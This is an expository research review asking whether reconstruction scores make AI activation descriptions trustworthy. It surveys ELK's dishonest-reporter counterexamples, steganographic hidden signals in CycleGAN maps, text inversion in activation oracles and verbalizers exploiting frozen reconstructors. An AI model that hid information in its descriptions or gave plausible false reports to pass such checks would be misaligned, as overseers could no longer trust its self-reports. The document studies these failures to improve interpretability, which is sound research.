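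Some true statements about an activation are useless. For example, "the model is processing text" is true of all activations. Denamganaï therefore measures how informative a statement is by the negative logarithm of the share of activations it is true of. That example scores zero, while a statement true of one activation in 1,000 scores about 10 bits. A good description should be true and score highly on this measure.

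In *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, Chalnev (2026) trained one copy of Qwen3-8B to describe activations from the middle of the model in up to 128 tokens, and another copy to rebuild the activations from those descriptions. The descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 in 95.7% of cases. But picking one activation from 1,000 requires the answers to only about ten yes-or-no questions, so a description can identify its source while getting a great deal wrong.

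One of Chalnev's examples of such a description comes from a word problem in which Alice gives some of her apples to Bob. At the word "She", the description had Sarah giving away marbles. A female character handing over counted objects is probably distinctive enough to identify the activation among 1,000 assorted ones, but the description is no use to someone who wants to know who gave what to whom.

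The descriptions also left out information that was in the activations. Chalnev gave the model short sums and took the activation just before the answer. For sums with two-digit answers, none of the 50 descriptions contained the right answer, and about half contained its first digit. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, got the first digit right every time. Probes also beat the descriptions on all six of Chalnev's classification tasks. On sentiment, the probe was right 88.5% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the descriptions.

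This is good evidence that identifying an activation doesn't require a good description of it. It is weaker evidence about Anthropic's system, which writes up to 500 tokens and had a different warm start. Chalnev's system was first trained on about 50,000 examples, in which the model either answered questions about behaviour or predicted nearby words. Chalnev suspects that the starting tasks matter a lot, because later training reinforces whatever the describer already does, whether that is describing the activation or guessing the original text.

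Based on the difference between the games, Denamganaï conjectures, without proving it, that training on reconstruction teaches a system to tell activations apart but doesn't reward it for separating true accounts of a single activation from false ones. If so, a system could play the generative game as well as possible and still be of little help in choosing between rival accounts.

Denamganaï gives several versions of the conjecture. The mildest is only that such a system can exist. For example, the verbalizer could write a sentence that identifies the activation perfectly, then add a claim about the model's plans that the reconstructor ignores. Reconstruction would then be perfect whether the claim was true or false.

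A more informative version sets a limit on how often a true account can beat a rival in which only a share w of the words differ:

success rate ≤ ½ + C × L × w ÷ (σ × √(2π))

L is the most that a change of wording can move the reconstruction, σ is the random variation in the scores, and C is a constant that depends on the geometry. Suppose C × L ÷ σ is 5. If the rival account differs from the true one in 2% of its words, the true account can win at most 54% of the time, barely better than chance. At 20%, the limit rises to 90%.

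The bound depends mostly on L. It is tight only if the reader responds weakly to small changes in wording. A reader that reacted strongly to a single "not" would have a large L and could do much better, and training could produce such a reader if small words made a big difference to the activations. In Denamganaï's experiment on one released system, true accounts beat slightly altered ones only a little more often than chance, which fits the conjecture. But he thinks the strongest version, that nearly every optimal system has this weakness, is probably false, because truth and good reconstruction may sometimes coincide.

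### An earlier version of the problem

Researchers encountered much of this difficulty before natural language autoencoders existed. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond. One part of it, the predictor, forecasts what a security camera will show. If a thief is going to steal the diamond and feed the camera a false picture, the predictor may contain this information even though the footage looks normal. The researchers want to train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions using the information in the predictor.

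An honest reporter translates the predictor's knowledge into human terms, while a dishonest one works out what a person watching the footage would believe and says that. If people judge the training examples correctly, both reporters give the same answers on them, so the examples alone can't show which one the training has produced.

One proposal by Christiano and colleagues comes close to a reconstruction test. An honest reporter is like a dictionary for one particular predictor, so it should contain a lot of information about how that predictor works. Training could therefore prefer reporters that help to compress the description of the predictor, or that work with few other predictors. They also found a counterexample. A dishonest reporter could memorise what its predictor should look like, quickly check for a match before each answer, and output nonsense if the check failed. If the check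 passed, it would give whatever answer people were inclined to believe. This reporter would work with only one predictor, so it would get the highest possible score without being honest. Memorising the predictor is easy if it is simple to describe, even if it is enormous.

This compresses the predictor as a whole, not its internal state at one moment. Proposals closer to a natural language autoencoder came soon afterwards, in a contest the researchers' organisation, the Alignment Research Center, held in early 2022. According to its *ELK prize results*, many entrants wanted to reward a reporter for answers that were useful to another AI. In the most common version, the other AI had to guess the predictor's activations. If we replace the answers with a free-form description, this is nearly Anthropic's objective.

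The organisation replied that the reporter could hide information in its phrasing, or give arbitrary answers to questions that people couldn't check and use those answers as a code. Some entrants tried to prevent this by stripping out the phrasing and requiring the answers to be consistent with one another. But a reporter might still find details that the rest of its story didn't determine, such as events on the dark side of the moon, and choose them to encode the information. Here the false statements help the reconstruction, whereas in Šekrst and Geld's example they merely don't harm it.

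Other entrants proposed compressing the predictor's state for nearly the opposite purpose. They wanted a compressed version that could still answer questions but couldn't be used to rebuild the camera footage, so that a dishonest reporter would have less to work with. The Alignment Research Center objected that the compressor could work out what a person would believe and store only that, which would be very compact but would preserve every human mistake. The Center wasn't sure that any real system could do this, since the simplest method would have to go through every possible world. It expected the best compressor to translate honestly in some places and imitate people in others.

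So the contest anticipated the weakness of reconstruction as a test of honesty more than the 2021 report did. But the organisation wanted a method that would work however the predictor worked, and a counterexample only had to be possible to count. Friedl and colleagues (2026) later proved in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no training based only on feedback about an agent's behaviour is certain to make it honest, even if the feedback is perfect during training. Their theorem also concerns certainty, and it isn't about reconstruction. None of these results shows how often a description with a good score is false.

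### How much a good score still counts

If the describer and the reader start in English and something keeps them close to it, a good reconstruction score can be strong evidence for some claims and almost no evidence for others, depending on how much more likely the score is if the claim is true than if it is false.

A good reconstruction score can strongly support one part of a description and barely support another. Suppose a description says that a text is about trademarks and that the model plans to flatter the user. Before seeing the score, we give each claim a 50% chance of being true. In this invented example, a good score occurs 90% of the time when the topic is right and 5% of the time when it is wrong, so seeing one raises the probability that the topic is right to about 95%, or odds of 18 to 1. A good score also occurs 90% of the time when the claim about flattery is true, but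 88% of the time when it is false, so the probability of that claim rises only to about 51%.

The arguments in this section show that reconstruction can't prove a description faithful, and they give good reasons to expect it to be weak evidence about a model's purposes. They don't show that it is weak evidence about everything. Relabelling is unlikely to be a problem for a pair that starts in English, and a description with completely the wrong subject is unlikely to lead an English-speaking reader to the right activation.

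An experiment by Zhang and Turner, summarised by Denamganaï, suggests that descriptions can still contain many errors when their language is fixed in advance. They trained two natural language autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B, warm-starting the first with ordinary descriptions and the second with implausible ones. After reinforcement learning, the FVE was 0.70 for the first and 0.68 for the second, but a language model judged 7.6% of the first system's claims plausible and only 0.7% of the second's.

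If reconstruction strongly favoured true claims, training should have made both systems' claims more plausible. The share of plausible claims rose from 0.08% to 0.7% in the system with the implausible start, but fell from 21% to 7.6% in the ordinary system. Plausible claims aren't always true, the judge may have made mistakes, and the experiment used one fairly small model. Still, after training, the systems differed tenfold in plausibility but by only 0.02 in FVE, so in this experiment the score was a poor guide to which system's claims were more believable. The choice of warm start mattered far more, and in Anthropic's system the warm start consists of Claude's guesses.

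## Whether copying or guesswork can pass the test

A describer that doesn't understand its source can still guess at it or quote it. People who translate questionnaires ran into both problems more than fifty years ago. The designers of a multilingual survey need the questions to mean the same thing in every version, but they usually can't read most of the versions. In *back-translation*, one bilingual person translates the questionnaire and another, who hasn't seen the original, translates it back. The designers compare the result with the original and discuss any differences with the translators.

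Brislin (1970), in *Back-Translation for Cross-Cultural Research*, studied the method with 94 bilingual people at the University of Guam, who translated six essays or translated them back. He warned that a text could come back unchanged even if the translation was bad. The two translators may share a rule for pairing words that aren't equivalent, such as "amigo" and "friend". "How many friends do you have?" then comes back intact, even if Spanish speakers would count different people than English speakers would. The back-translator may also be skilled enough to repair a poor translation. Or the first translator may keep the grammar of the original. A bilingual reader can easily turn Spanish words in English order back into English, but someone who speaks only Spanish may not understand them.

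The shared rule is a small hidden encoding, the repair is guesswork by the reader, and the borrowed grammar is a kind of copying. All three can go unnoticed because the back-translator knows both languages. Most people who answer the questionnaire know only one, so Brislin thought even a careful translation had to be tried out on them. In one kind of trial, interviewers ask randomly chosen respondents to explain an answer, and a bizarre explanation suggests that the translation didn't convey the question. Brislin also mentions an earlier proposal to give people instructions in either language and check whether they make the same movements. Neither trial requires anyone to reconstruct the original wording, so a translation can't pass just by preserving that wording.

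Translation researchers also use the term "back-translation" for a method of making training data, which Sennrich and colleagues described in 2016. For example, a program translates genuine German sentences into English, and the resulting pairs are used to train a program that translates English into German. Some of the English will be wrong, but *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness* notes that models tolerate some noise in their training data. The technique's success is therefore not evidence that a round trip can tell a good translation from a bad one.

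### Copying in machine translation

Somers tested whether round trips could help people choose between translation programs. He used five free online programs to translate four texts of about 100 sentences and then translate them back. He scored each translation against a model translation and each round trip against the original text. If round trips were a good guide to quality, the correlation between the two scores would be close to 1. With BLEU, which measures shared words and phrases, it was −0.04, so there was practically no relationship. With another measure of shared words it was 0.61, which Somers still thought nowhere near useful.

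He also compared three easy texts (*Goldilocks*, some weather forecasts and a tourist's phrase book) with three harder ones. The program translated the easy texts better, but the round trips made all six look about equally difficult.

Somers blamed the programs' habit of translating word for word whenever they couldn't analyse a sentence. On the way back, the same word pairs restored most of the original vocabulary, however bad the translation was. Round-trip scores therefore overstated a program's quality most when its translation was worst. BLEU added to the problem by rewarding the restored words, and Somers suspected that human ratings might have produced a different result. Later work gives this suspicion some support. In *Revisiting Round-trip Translation for Quality Estimation*, Moon, Cho and Park (2020) compared the meaning of the original and the back-translation instead of their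 wording. Their scores agreed with human judgements better than those of the entries in a 2019 competition for estimating translation quality.

In *Rethinking Round-Trip Translation for Machine Translation Evaluation*, Zhuo, Xu and colleagues (2022) directly tested the effect of copying. They used an older, statistical translation program, which normally copies any word it doesn't know into its output. If it leaves "Biotech" in a German sentence, the word comes back unchanged when the sentence is translated back into English. A better program might write "Biotechnologie", get "Biotechnology" back, and lose points because the original said "Biotech".

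The researchers trained five versions of the program and ran them on six language pairs, once with copying and once with an instruction to drop unknown words. With copying, the correlation between round-trip scores and translation scores was between −0.90 and −1.00, so versions that translated worse tended to score higher on round trips. Without copying, the correlation was between 0.99 and 1.00.

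These figures make the round trip look more reliable than it was. A rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the versions, ranged from 0.20 to 1.00 once the copying stopped. Five versions make ten pairs, and a rank correlation of 0.20 means the round trip put only six pairs in the right order. The two kinds of correlation can differ this much if one version is far worse than the others and the rest are nearly tied. The experiment is still strong evidence that copying caused the reversal, because the researchers changed nothing else.

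Modern neural programs copy less. In English-to-German translations, about 10% of the words matched the original, compared with 21% for the statistical program, and most of the matches were names that are the same in both languages. Zhuo and colleagues tested two neural programs on 380 language pairs. Scores for translating one language into another, such as English into German, correlated at between 0.53 and 0.93 with scores for round trips that started in the first language, depending on the program and the measure, and at between 0.88 and 0.96 with scores for round trips that started in the second.

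The second range is higher because a round trip from German ends with the step we want to assess, the translation from English into German. The program doing that translation is the reader, so the best correlations show that a round trip is a good measure of the reader's skill. To judge the text in the middle, we have to rely on the lower range, and even that correlation may be partly due to some languages being hard to translate in both directions.

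Round trips are also much less informative about single sentences than about whole translation programs. Zhuo and colleagues combined four round-trip scores to predict human ratings of individual translations. The predictions had a correlation with the ratings of 0.22 for Chinese to English and 0.44 for English to German. COMET, a program trained to estimate translation quality, reached 0.47 and 0.64 on its own, and adding the round-trip scores raised these only to 0.48 and 0.67. Deciding whether to trust one description of one activation is similar to judging the translation of a single sentence.

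Changing the reader can expose copying. Zhuo and colleagues had all the competing programs translate each program's output back, instead of just the program that produced it, and averaged the results. They tried this with three neural programs and two statistical ones that copied. The quality estimates from ordinary round trips correlated at −0.30 with the programs' actual scores, while the new estimates correlated at 0.98. The new method also identified both copying programs in all four language pairs, whereas the ordinary method never did. A reader that doesn't share the describer's word pairs is presumably worse at undoing its mistakes. But changing the reader might not catch a program that left a whole English sentence untranslated, since any reader asked for English could return it unchanged.

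Researchers now use round trips to test general language models too. In *M-GATE* (2026), a model translates 100 English sentences into each of 29 languages and then translates them back in a separate request with no other context. The separate request keeps the model from looking at the original, but the translation can still carry over English wording. *M-GATE* also acknowledges that its score mixes the quality of the two directions.

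### Programs rebuilt from their descriptions

Computer code makes it easier to measure how much of a round trip is guesswork. In *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, a model describes a few lines of a program in at most 128 characters. The researchers replace the lines with the description, written as a note to the programmer, and ask the model to write the missing code. The round trip succeeds if the program then passes its tests.

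Across seven models, the success rate correlated at 0.96 with scores on each of two standard coding benchmarks. Those benchmarks measure how well a model writes code from people's descriptions of a task, so as with translation, the correlation is mostly evidence that the test measures the reader.

The surrounding code often gives away what is missing. A model that sees the function name "is_palindrome" hardly needs a description. The researchers therefore repeat the test with a note that just reads "TODO: Implement." and subtract the result:

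forward lift = success rate with the description − success rate with the empty note

On the HumanEval benchmark, Google's Gemini Nano 2 succeeded 18.9% of the time. It would have succeeded 15.2% of the time without a description, a lift of 3.7 percentage points, so guesswork could account for four-fifths of its score. One version of PaLM 2, an older Google model, succeeded 18.3% of the time with a lift of 9.8 points. Its descriptions apparently gave its reader more help, even though its round-trip score was slightly lower. The code-documentation equivalence test needs a similar baseline because it lets the reader see the whole surrounding file.

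Guessing is much harder when the source is a change to a program. In a second experiment, the model described the difference between an old and a new version, then tried to produce the new version from the old one and the description. Gemini Pro got the new version exactly right 12.9% of the time, and 12.4 points of this were lift. The danger here was copying, because most changes affect only a small part of the code, so returning the old version untouched gets a high BLEU score. Gemini Pro scored 73.7% on BLEU and Gemini Nano 2 scored 72.3%, even though Pro was exactly right more than twice as often.

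Forward lift doesn't detect a description that copies the code, because a copy helps the reader enormously. The 128-character limit makes long passages difficult to copy, but in tests on 58 open-source projects the deleted passages were 32 to 384 characters long, so some could have fitted whole into their descriptions. The researchers noticed that models often listed the operations one by one instead of explaining their purpose, especially for short passages. They think outright copying is unlikely in a model with ordinary training, but warn that it could arise naturally if someone trained a model to maximise the round-trip score. Anthropic uses this kind of training to produce its verbalizers, which sometimes quote their input.

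An inaccurate description can pass even a strict test. The researchers had to discard about 40% of the passages they first selected from the projects because deleting them made no difference to the test results, so any description of them would have passed. One description that passed included an instruction to "discard the oldest element" of a queue, although the original line only read that element without removing it. The rebuilt program still worked because this type of queue automatically drops its oldest element when it is full and a new one arrives.

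### Captions rebuilt as pictures

Copying is harder still when the source is a photograph, since a short caption can't contain its pixels. In *Cycle Consistency as Reward*, Bahng, Chan and colleagues (2025) had eleven models caption the same photographs in at most 77 tokens. An image generator, Stable Diffusion 3, made a picture from each caption, and another program measured how similar the picture was to the photograph. When two captions of the same photograph were compared, the one that produced the more similar picture counted as better. The researchers used these comparisons to train a reward model that scores captions without generating pictures.

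Programs that train together can hide signals even in images, but Stable Diffusion 3 was trained separately. It could still add details that the caption leaves out. Asked for a kitchen, it may well draw a kettle whether or not the caption mentions one. Comparing two captions should cancel out much of this guesswork because both benefit from it, much as subtracting the result for the empty note does for code.

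With these precautions, the round trip was a modestly useful guide to quality. It agreed with human preferences 58.6% of the time on one set of captions and 61.2% on another, where chance would give 50%. GPT-4o did about equally well, at 61.3% and 60.0%. The best reward model, which the researchers also trained on round trips from text to image and back, reached 66.5% and 63.8%.

Bahng and colleagues then used their reward model to choose the best of 250 captions for each image. It chose detailed captions, but they were less accurate than those chosen by VQAScore, which uses a model to check whether the image shows what the caption describes. A reconstruction score could easily have this effect, because leaving out a large object changes the reconstructed image a lot, while a small invented detail may hardly change it. The generator also made mistakes. In one case it drew a good, detailed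 caption badly, and a short caption scored higher.

Training on the comparisons did not make the captioning model Qwen-VL-Chat less truthful. Its score on a test of detailed captions rose from 26.5 to 30.6, and it improved slightly on a test of invented content. This is encouraging for defenders of reconstruction. But the researchers had collected all the comparisons in advance, so unlike a verbalizer trained by reinforcement learning, the model couldn't keep trying new wordings on the generator until it found one that worked for the wrong reasons.

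### When a description of an activation restates the text

Activations allow more copying than photographs do, because they often contain enough information to recover the nearby words. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* describes this problem in activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In about 600,000 of the oracles' million or so training examples, the task was to give the words before or after a given position. An oracle might therefore report that a model is "uncertain about modular arithmetic" only because that phrase's last two words appear just before the activation. This is text inversion, and anyone could get the same answer more easily by reading the text.

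The researchers changed the model's state while keeping the words the same. They gave Qwen3-32B a problem with all the necessary information, such as the length and width of a swimming pool, and a version with some of it missing. They then took a neutral phrase from the model's answer to the complete problem, such as "That means we only need to", and inserted it into its answer to the incomplete one. The oracle received activations from these identical words in both answers, though the model lacked information in only one. When asked whether the model lacked information, the oracle gave the same answer for both versions in 53 of 54 cases.

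The result suggests that the oracle relied on the words, but this assumes that the model represented its confusion at those particular words. If the model was confused in general but did not represent it there, a faithful oracle would have had nothing to report. A simple classifier trained on the same activations could have tested this. The researchers did train one in a separate experiment, to detect whether a model had changed its answer to please the user. Given one correct and one incorrect case, the classifier ranked them properly 77% of the time, compared with 55% to 60% for the oracle. However, they evaluated the classifier on its own training examples, which weakens the comparison.

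In another experiment, the researchers changed a model's earlier reasoning to give it a different reason for second thoughts, but kept the words under study the same. The oracle's answer matched the new reason in 8 of 15 cases. In one of these, the model originally checked 17 × 23 = 391 by algebra but checked only the last digit in the altered version, and the oracle's answer changed from algebra to digits. But in all eight cases, the correct answer restated a word that appeared immediately before the activation.

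An oracle may also answer from what it learned in training. The researchers asked about topics on which Chinese models conceal facts. The oracle was itself made from a Chinese model and had already learned those facts. It did as well or better when they gave it no activations.

Some results suggest that oracles do read the activations. Researchers added a "pirate" signal to a model's internal state but kept it too weak to affect the model's writing noticeably. The oracle detected the signal, while a language model that read the same text found nothing unusual. Text inversion can't explain this, although an artificial signal may be easier to read than a model's ordinary states.

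The conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends that all future evaluations include a run without activations and tasks on which text inversion can't help. Training can also discourage text inversion. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports that oracles were modestly but significantly less vague and invented less when their training questions were chosen so that restating the text couldn't answer them.

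### What the describer already knows

A describer can also combine recovered text with prior knowledge. If it recovers the words "United States" from an activation, it can guess and report that the model is representing dollars, even if the model isn't. Running the describer without activations wouldn't expose the guess, because the describer needs the activation to recover the country's name.

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) designed experiments to detect "privileged" information, which someone can get by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. Their first experiment used six kinds of factual question from earlier research, such as which currency a country uses. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains a model to answer questions from another model's activations. With Llama 3.1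 8B, LIT was right 64% of the time, and so was the model when it read the text instead. With Ministral 8B, LIT was right 61% of the time, compared with 68% for reading the text.

They next trained a separate model to recover the input text from the activations and gave the recovered text, with its errors, to an ordinary copy of Llama. Llama's answers were again right 64% of the time, averaged over the six kinds of question. These results show that we can't use questions of this kind to determine whether LIT worked by recovering the text.

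To find out where the answers came from, Li and colleagues gave the target model knowledge that the describer lacked. They invented people, each with a country, a favourite food and four other attributes, and trained the target on their biographies. In one version, the attributes matched what someone might guess from the name, and LIT named the right country 72% of the time. When they shuffled the attributes between people and trained a new target, its accuracy fell to 3%. Its answers now matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones the new target had learned. When Li and colleagues made up both the names and the attributes entirely, LIT got nothing right.

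The researchers then trained the describer on facts about some of these made-up people as well. LIT's accuracy rose to an average of 24% over the six attributes when the target had also been trained on those facts, and was 27% when the target had not. A describer that only reported the target's knowledge should have scored zero when the target had none. Some of the correct answers were probably luck, since each attribute had at most ten possible values, but the comparison gives no sign that the target's knowledge contributed anything.

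The failures with made-up people are harder to interpret. A simple classifier trained on the target's activations was right only about 25% of the time, so the activations may have held little of this information in a readable form. A model can store a fact about a person in its weights without the fact appearing in its activations every time the person is named. This could explain why a describer left the fact out, but not why it supplied facts that the target never learned.

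Li and colleagues studied models of only about 8 billion parameters and methods that don't train on reconstruction. A natural language autoencoder scores lower if its description leads the reconstructor to the wrong activation, which might discourage some invented details. But the verbalizer and the reconstructor are copies of the target model and share most of its knowledge. If the verbalizer recovers a name and adds facts commonly associated with it, the reconstructor will probably make the same associations, so the additions may not lower the score. The audit of the misaligned model left a similar doubt about the verbalizer's prior knowledge.

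Text inversion can't fully explain Bazzani and Mossing's results with natural language autoencoders, because the descriptions helped Qwen3-8B more than the text itself did.

### An experiment that could settle the question

A describer that reads the internal state should respond differently from one that recovers the text, with or without its own knowledge:

| Test | It reads the state | It restates the text | It recovers the text and adds its own knowledge |
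|---|---|---|---|
| The words stay the same but the state changes | The answer changes to match | The answer stays the same | The answer stays the same |
| The target's state holds a fact the describer doesn't know | It gives the fact | It doesn't give the fact | It doesn't give the fact |
| The describer knows a fact the target doesn't | It doesn't give the fact | It doesn't give the fact | It gives the fact |

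Li and colleagues suggest collecting inputs to which the target and the describer respond differently, then checking whether the describer changes its response when it receives the target's activations. A stricter version would use two copies of a model as targets. We would train one copy to believe that an invented woman, Alice Tarn, comes from Peru, and the other that she comes from Norway. We would do the same for 99 other invented people, with a different pair of countries for each. Both copies would then read the same sentences, which mention the names but not the countries, and a single describer that has never encountered these people would describe the 200 activations.

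A describer that relies only on the text and its own knowledge can't tell the two copies apart. Whatever it writes about Alice can be right for at most one of them, so on average it can't name the correct country for more than 100 of the 200 activations. If it gets 160 right, it must be using something in the activations beyond the text. If it gets 100 or fewer, we would need a classifier to confirm that the activations really differed by country before attributing the low score to the describer.

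With a natural language autoencoder, we could also swap "Peru" and "Norway" in the two descriptions of Alice and measure the reconstruction error again. If the error rises, the reconstruction score rewarded the verbalizer for getting her country right. If it stays the same, a correct answer must have come from something other than training on that score, such as the warm start.

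## Whether joint training produces hidden signals

A describer can copy or guess alone, but a private code also depends on the reader, so it is most likely to appear when the two train together. In the clearest known case, two programs trained together to convert aerial photographs into street maps and back, and they hid the photographs inside the maps.

### How CycleGAN translates images

*Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Park and colleagues, 2017) introduced CycleGAN, which converts one kind of image into another, such as horses into zebras. Earlier programs learned from matched pairs, but there are no photographs of a particular horse as a zebra. CycleGAN needs only a collection of images of each kind.

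For aerial photographs and street maps, it trains four networks together. Two are translators, one turning photographs into maps and the other turning maps into photographs. The other two are discriminators, which learn to distinguish real images from generated ones, one for maps and one for photographs. Each translator learns to produce images that the corresponding discriminator classifies as real.

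Realism alone isn't enough, because a translator could turn a photograph of a harbour into a convincing map of a suburb. The judge wouldn't object, since it never checks the map against the photograph. Zhu and colleagues therefore borrowed the idea of back-translation and added a penalty for failed round trips:

cycle loss = average of ‖P(M(x)) − x‖ + average of ‖M(P(y)) − y‖

Here x is a photograph, y is a map, M turns photographs into maps, and P turns maps into photographs. The double bars stand for the difference between two images, added up pixel by pixel. Training minimises ten times this loss plus the losses for realism.

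Zhu and colleagues note that CycleGAN amounts to two autoencoders, each of which must convert its input into an image of the other kind and back. When the input is a photograph, M is the describer, the map is the description and P is the reader. The judge of maps works roughly like the drift penalty in a natural language autoencoder, because it keeps the description looking normal.

The design assumes that the two translators can be exact inverses, which requires every photograph to have its own map. But real street maps show a roof as a plain shape, regardless of its color or what is lying on it, so many photographs share one correct map. A translator that used only the shapes on the map could at best produce a plausible roof, but the cycle loss penalizes any difference from the original.

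### A photograph hidden in a map

In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps, then gave it photographs it hadn't seen. One showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The roof looked solid grey in the generated map, but the reconstructed photograph had all the dots in place. The same thing happened with nearly every photograph they tried, and with other kinds of images.

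When they increased the local contrast of the generated map, they found fine variations in areas that had looked blank. To test whether the reader was using these variations, they added random noise to the maps of 50 photographs before translating them back. Noise with a standard deviation of 3/256, or about three of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file, is too faint for people to see, but it changed the reconstructions almost as much as any amount of noise did. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards some fine detail, also destroyed the reconstruction.

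Noise that varied smoothly across the map did far less damage, so the information about the photograph was mostly in tiny differences between neighbouring pixels. These differences do not change the visible shapes of the map.

These differences can carry a lot of information. A 256-by-256-pixel colour image contains 196,608 values. If a describer could raise each value by one level or leave it alone, it could in principle send 196,608 bits, or about 25 kilobytes, without visibly changing the map.

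Chu and colleagues also pasted a tree into a photograph of a field, in two different places, and recorded how each tree changed the generated map. Each change spread far beyond the tree's location. When they added both changes to the original map, both trees appeared in the reconstruction. A hidden code can therefore combine its signals much as a language combines words, at least for small changes to one image. When they added the change for a tree to the map of a different place, it didn't always produce a tree.

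One experiment started with a map and an unrelated photograph, and adjusted the map's pixels little by little to bring the reader's output closer to the photograph. A faint change to almost any map was enough to make the reader produce a photograph of a different place, even though the altered map looked the same as the original.

The change needed for this became smaller as CycleGAN's training went on. Chu and colleagues take the decrease as a sign that the reader had adapted to the describer to some extent, becoming more responsive to faint signals as the describer came to use them.

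### What made the code possible

The maps had to leave out details that the reconstruction score rewarded recovering, the reader adapted to the describer, and the discriminator that judged realism didn't stop the hidden signal. Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko (2019), in *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs*, suggest that the discriminator missed the signal because it was never given a real map and a generated map of the same place. It had to learn what maps look like in general, which made a faint pattern hard to detect.

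Hidden signals may arise even when a translation doesn't have to lose detail. Bashkirova and colleagues also trained CycleGAN to replace one computer-generated actor with another, keeping the action, background and lighting the same. Every image had one correct counterpart, so a correct translation would have allowed full recovery. The reconstructions were still about six times as sensitive to noise as those of a version trained to resist it, apparently because hiding a signal was easier than learning the correct translation.

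Freezing the reader doesn't help much either. In the experiment with the unrelated photograph, the reader was fixed and only the map changed. *Exploring generalization in NLAs*, an informal account of an attempt to reproduce Anthropic's method, reports a similar problem with text, where a verbalizer learned to exploit a frozen reconstructor. The post's author therefore retrained the reconstructor every ten steps. Although a frozen reader never trains on the describer's output, the describer still trains on the reader's scores. To be a fair check, a reader must also have had no part in the describer's training.

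### Attempts to remove the signal

Bashkirova and colleagues tested two remedies on aerial photographs and on scenes from the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. The descriptions of the game scenes were maps that colour each pixel by what it shows, such as road, tree or building. In one case, CycleGAN coloured a car partly as a building and partly as a tree, then restored the car perfectly from this visibly false description.

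The first remedy adds noise to the map during training, before the reader receives it. The noise is about as strong as the hidden signal and masks it, so sending it doesn't help the describer. The second remedy adds another judge, which receives the original image and its reconstruction in random order and guesses which is the fake. Unlike the ordinary judge, it can compare two images of the same scene.

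To measure how much the reader relied on a hidden signal, the researchers replaced every colour in the map with the nearest one from the official palette. This wipes out faint variations, and the resulting rise in reconstruction error shows how much the reader had used them. They also measured how much random noise disturbed the reconstruction. Lower numbers are better throughout:

| Version | Game scenes: rise in error | Game scenes: sensitivity to noise | Aerial photographs: rise in error | Aerial photographs: sensitivity to noise |
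|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CycleGAN | 27.4 | 447 | 21.8 | 251 |
| Trained with noise | 9.2 | 94 | 12.3 | 222 |
| Trained with the extra judge | 11.4 | 213 | 7.5 | 235 |

Both remedies reduced the reliance on hidden signals without eliminating it. The results for the game scenes probably overstate their effect, because the researchers also gave the cycle loss less weight in the two modified versions. The fairest comparison is between the original and the noise-trained version on aerial photographs, where the cycle loss had the same weight in both. Noise training cut the rise in error there by almost half but hardly changed the sensitivity to noise.

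The descriptions improved only a little. On the game scenes, average labelling accuracy rose from 22.6% to 24.0% with noise and 23.7% with the extra judge, while a system trained on matched pairs reached 40.4%, so most of the false labels had some other cause. By the palette measure, another system, UNIT, relied much less on faint signals than CycleGAN did, but its accuracy was only 7.5%.

The version with the extra judge still hid some road markings. When given a white and green truck, a combination that its training images didn't include, it labelled the green part as vegetation and the white part as a building, and the reader turned these labels back into a rough truck. The false labels were a visible code for the colours the reader should paint. Faint noise can't remove a code like this, because a false "vegetation" label is as robust to noise as a true one.

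Another remedy is to represent the missing detail separately. *StegoGAN* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2019 system that used an extra variable for what a photograph contains and a label map lacks. Some later systems instead drop the requirement to recover the more detailed image.

StegoGAN explicitly separates the mismatched information. Wu and colleagues designed it to stop image translators from adding made-up content. For example, if the training maps include place names, a translator may add imaginary names to its own maps to pass the realism check.

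When StegoGAN translates a map into a photograph and back, it first converts the map into internal features. A small network scores each feature from 0 (photographs have an equivalent) to 1 (they don't), and only the part with an equivalent goes into the photograph. The system then adds noise to the photograph to destroy any faint signal. It passes the rest of the features, such as those for place names, directly to the reader, the network that rebuilds the map, so the reader can restore the names without a signal hidden in the photograph. In normal use the system runs without this extra channel, and training has put less pressure on it to invent names.

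On French maps, 74.8% of StegoGAN's pixels were close to the correct colour, compared with 57.6% for CycleGAN. Wu and colleagues also trained both systems to convert one type of brain scan into another, with tumours in 60% of the target scans. When they tested the systems on healthy brains, a tumour detector flagged 21.9 of every 10,000 pixels in CycleGAN's scans and 1.1 in StegoGAN's.

The separation was imprecise. On the French maps, the network flagged about 81% of the place-name text, but only about 26% of what it flagged was text. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that deciding what has no equivalent is partly subjective. A text describer could likewise send a few numbers with its description for whatever it couldn't put into words. Training would then be less likely to make it misuse the words, but people couldn't read the numbers.

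### Agents that invent their own words

Text has less room for hidden signals than an image does. A describer can't change a word slightly, as it could a pixel, and even if it had two equally natural choices at each of 500 tokens, it could hide only 500 bits. But a describer and a reader trained together can still learn to use whole words with odd meanings, especially if they start training without knowing a language.

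Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, studied a game that Lazaridou and colleagues had designed a year earlier. Two small networks, a sender and a receiver, are given the same two photographs of different things, such as a beaver and a bayonet. The sender knows which is the target and sends one of 100 initially meaningless symbols. The receiver then picks a photograph, and both get a reward if it is the target.

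The best pair succeeded 100% of the time on new photographs. To test whether the symbols had come to mean things like "beaver", Bouchacourt and Baroni replaced the photographs with random noise, which shows no objects. The pair still succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

In a harder version, the receiver got different photographs of a beaver and a bayonet than the sender did, which should have forced the pair to communicate about the objects. The best pair trained this way succeeded 83% of the time on new photographs and 87% of the time on noise. When the researchers switched which of two noise images was the target, the sender's preferred symbol changed in more than 99% of cases. The symbols apparently encoded some difference between the two images rather than what either showed.

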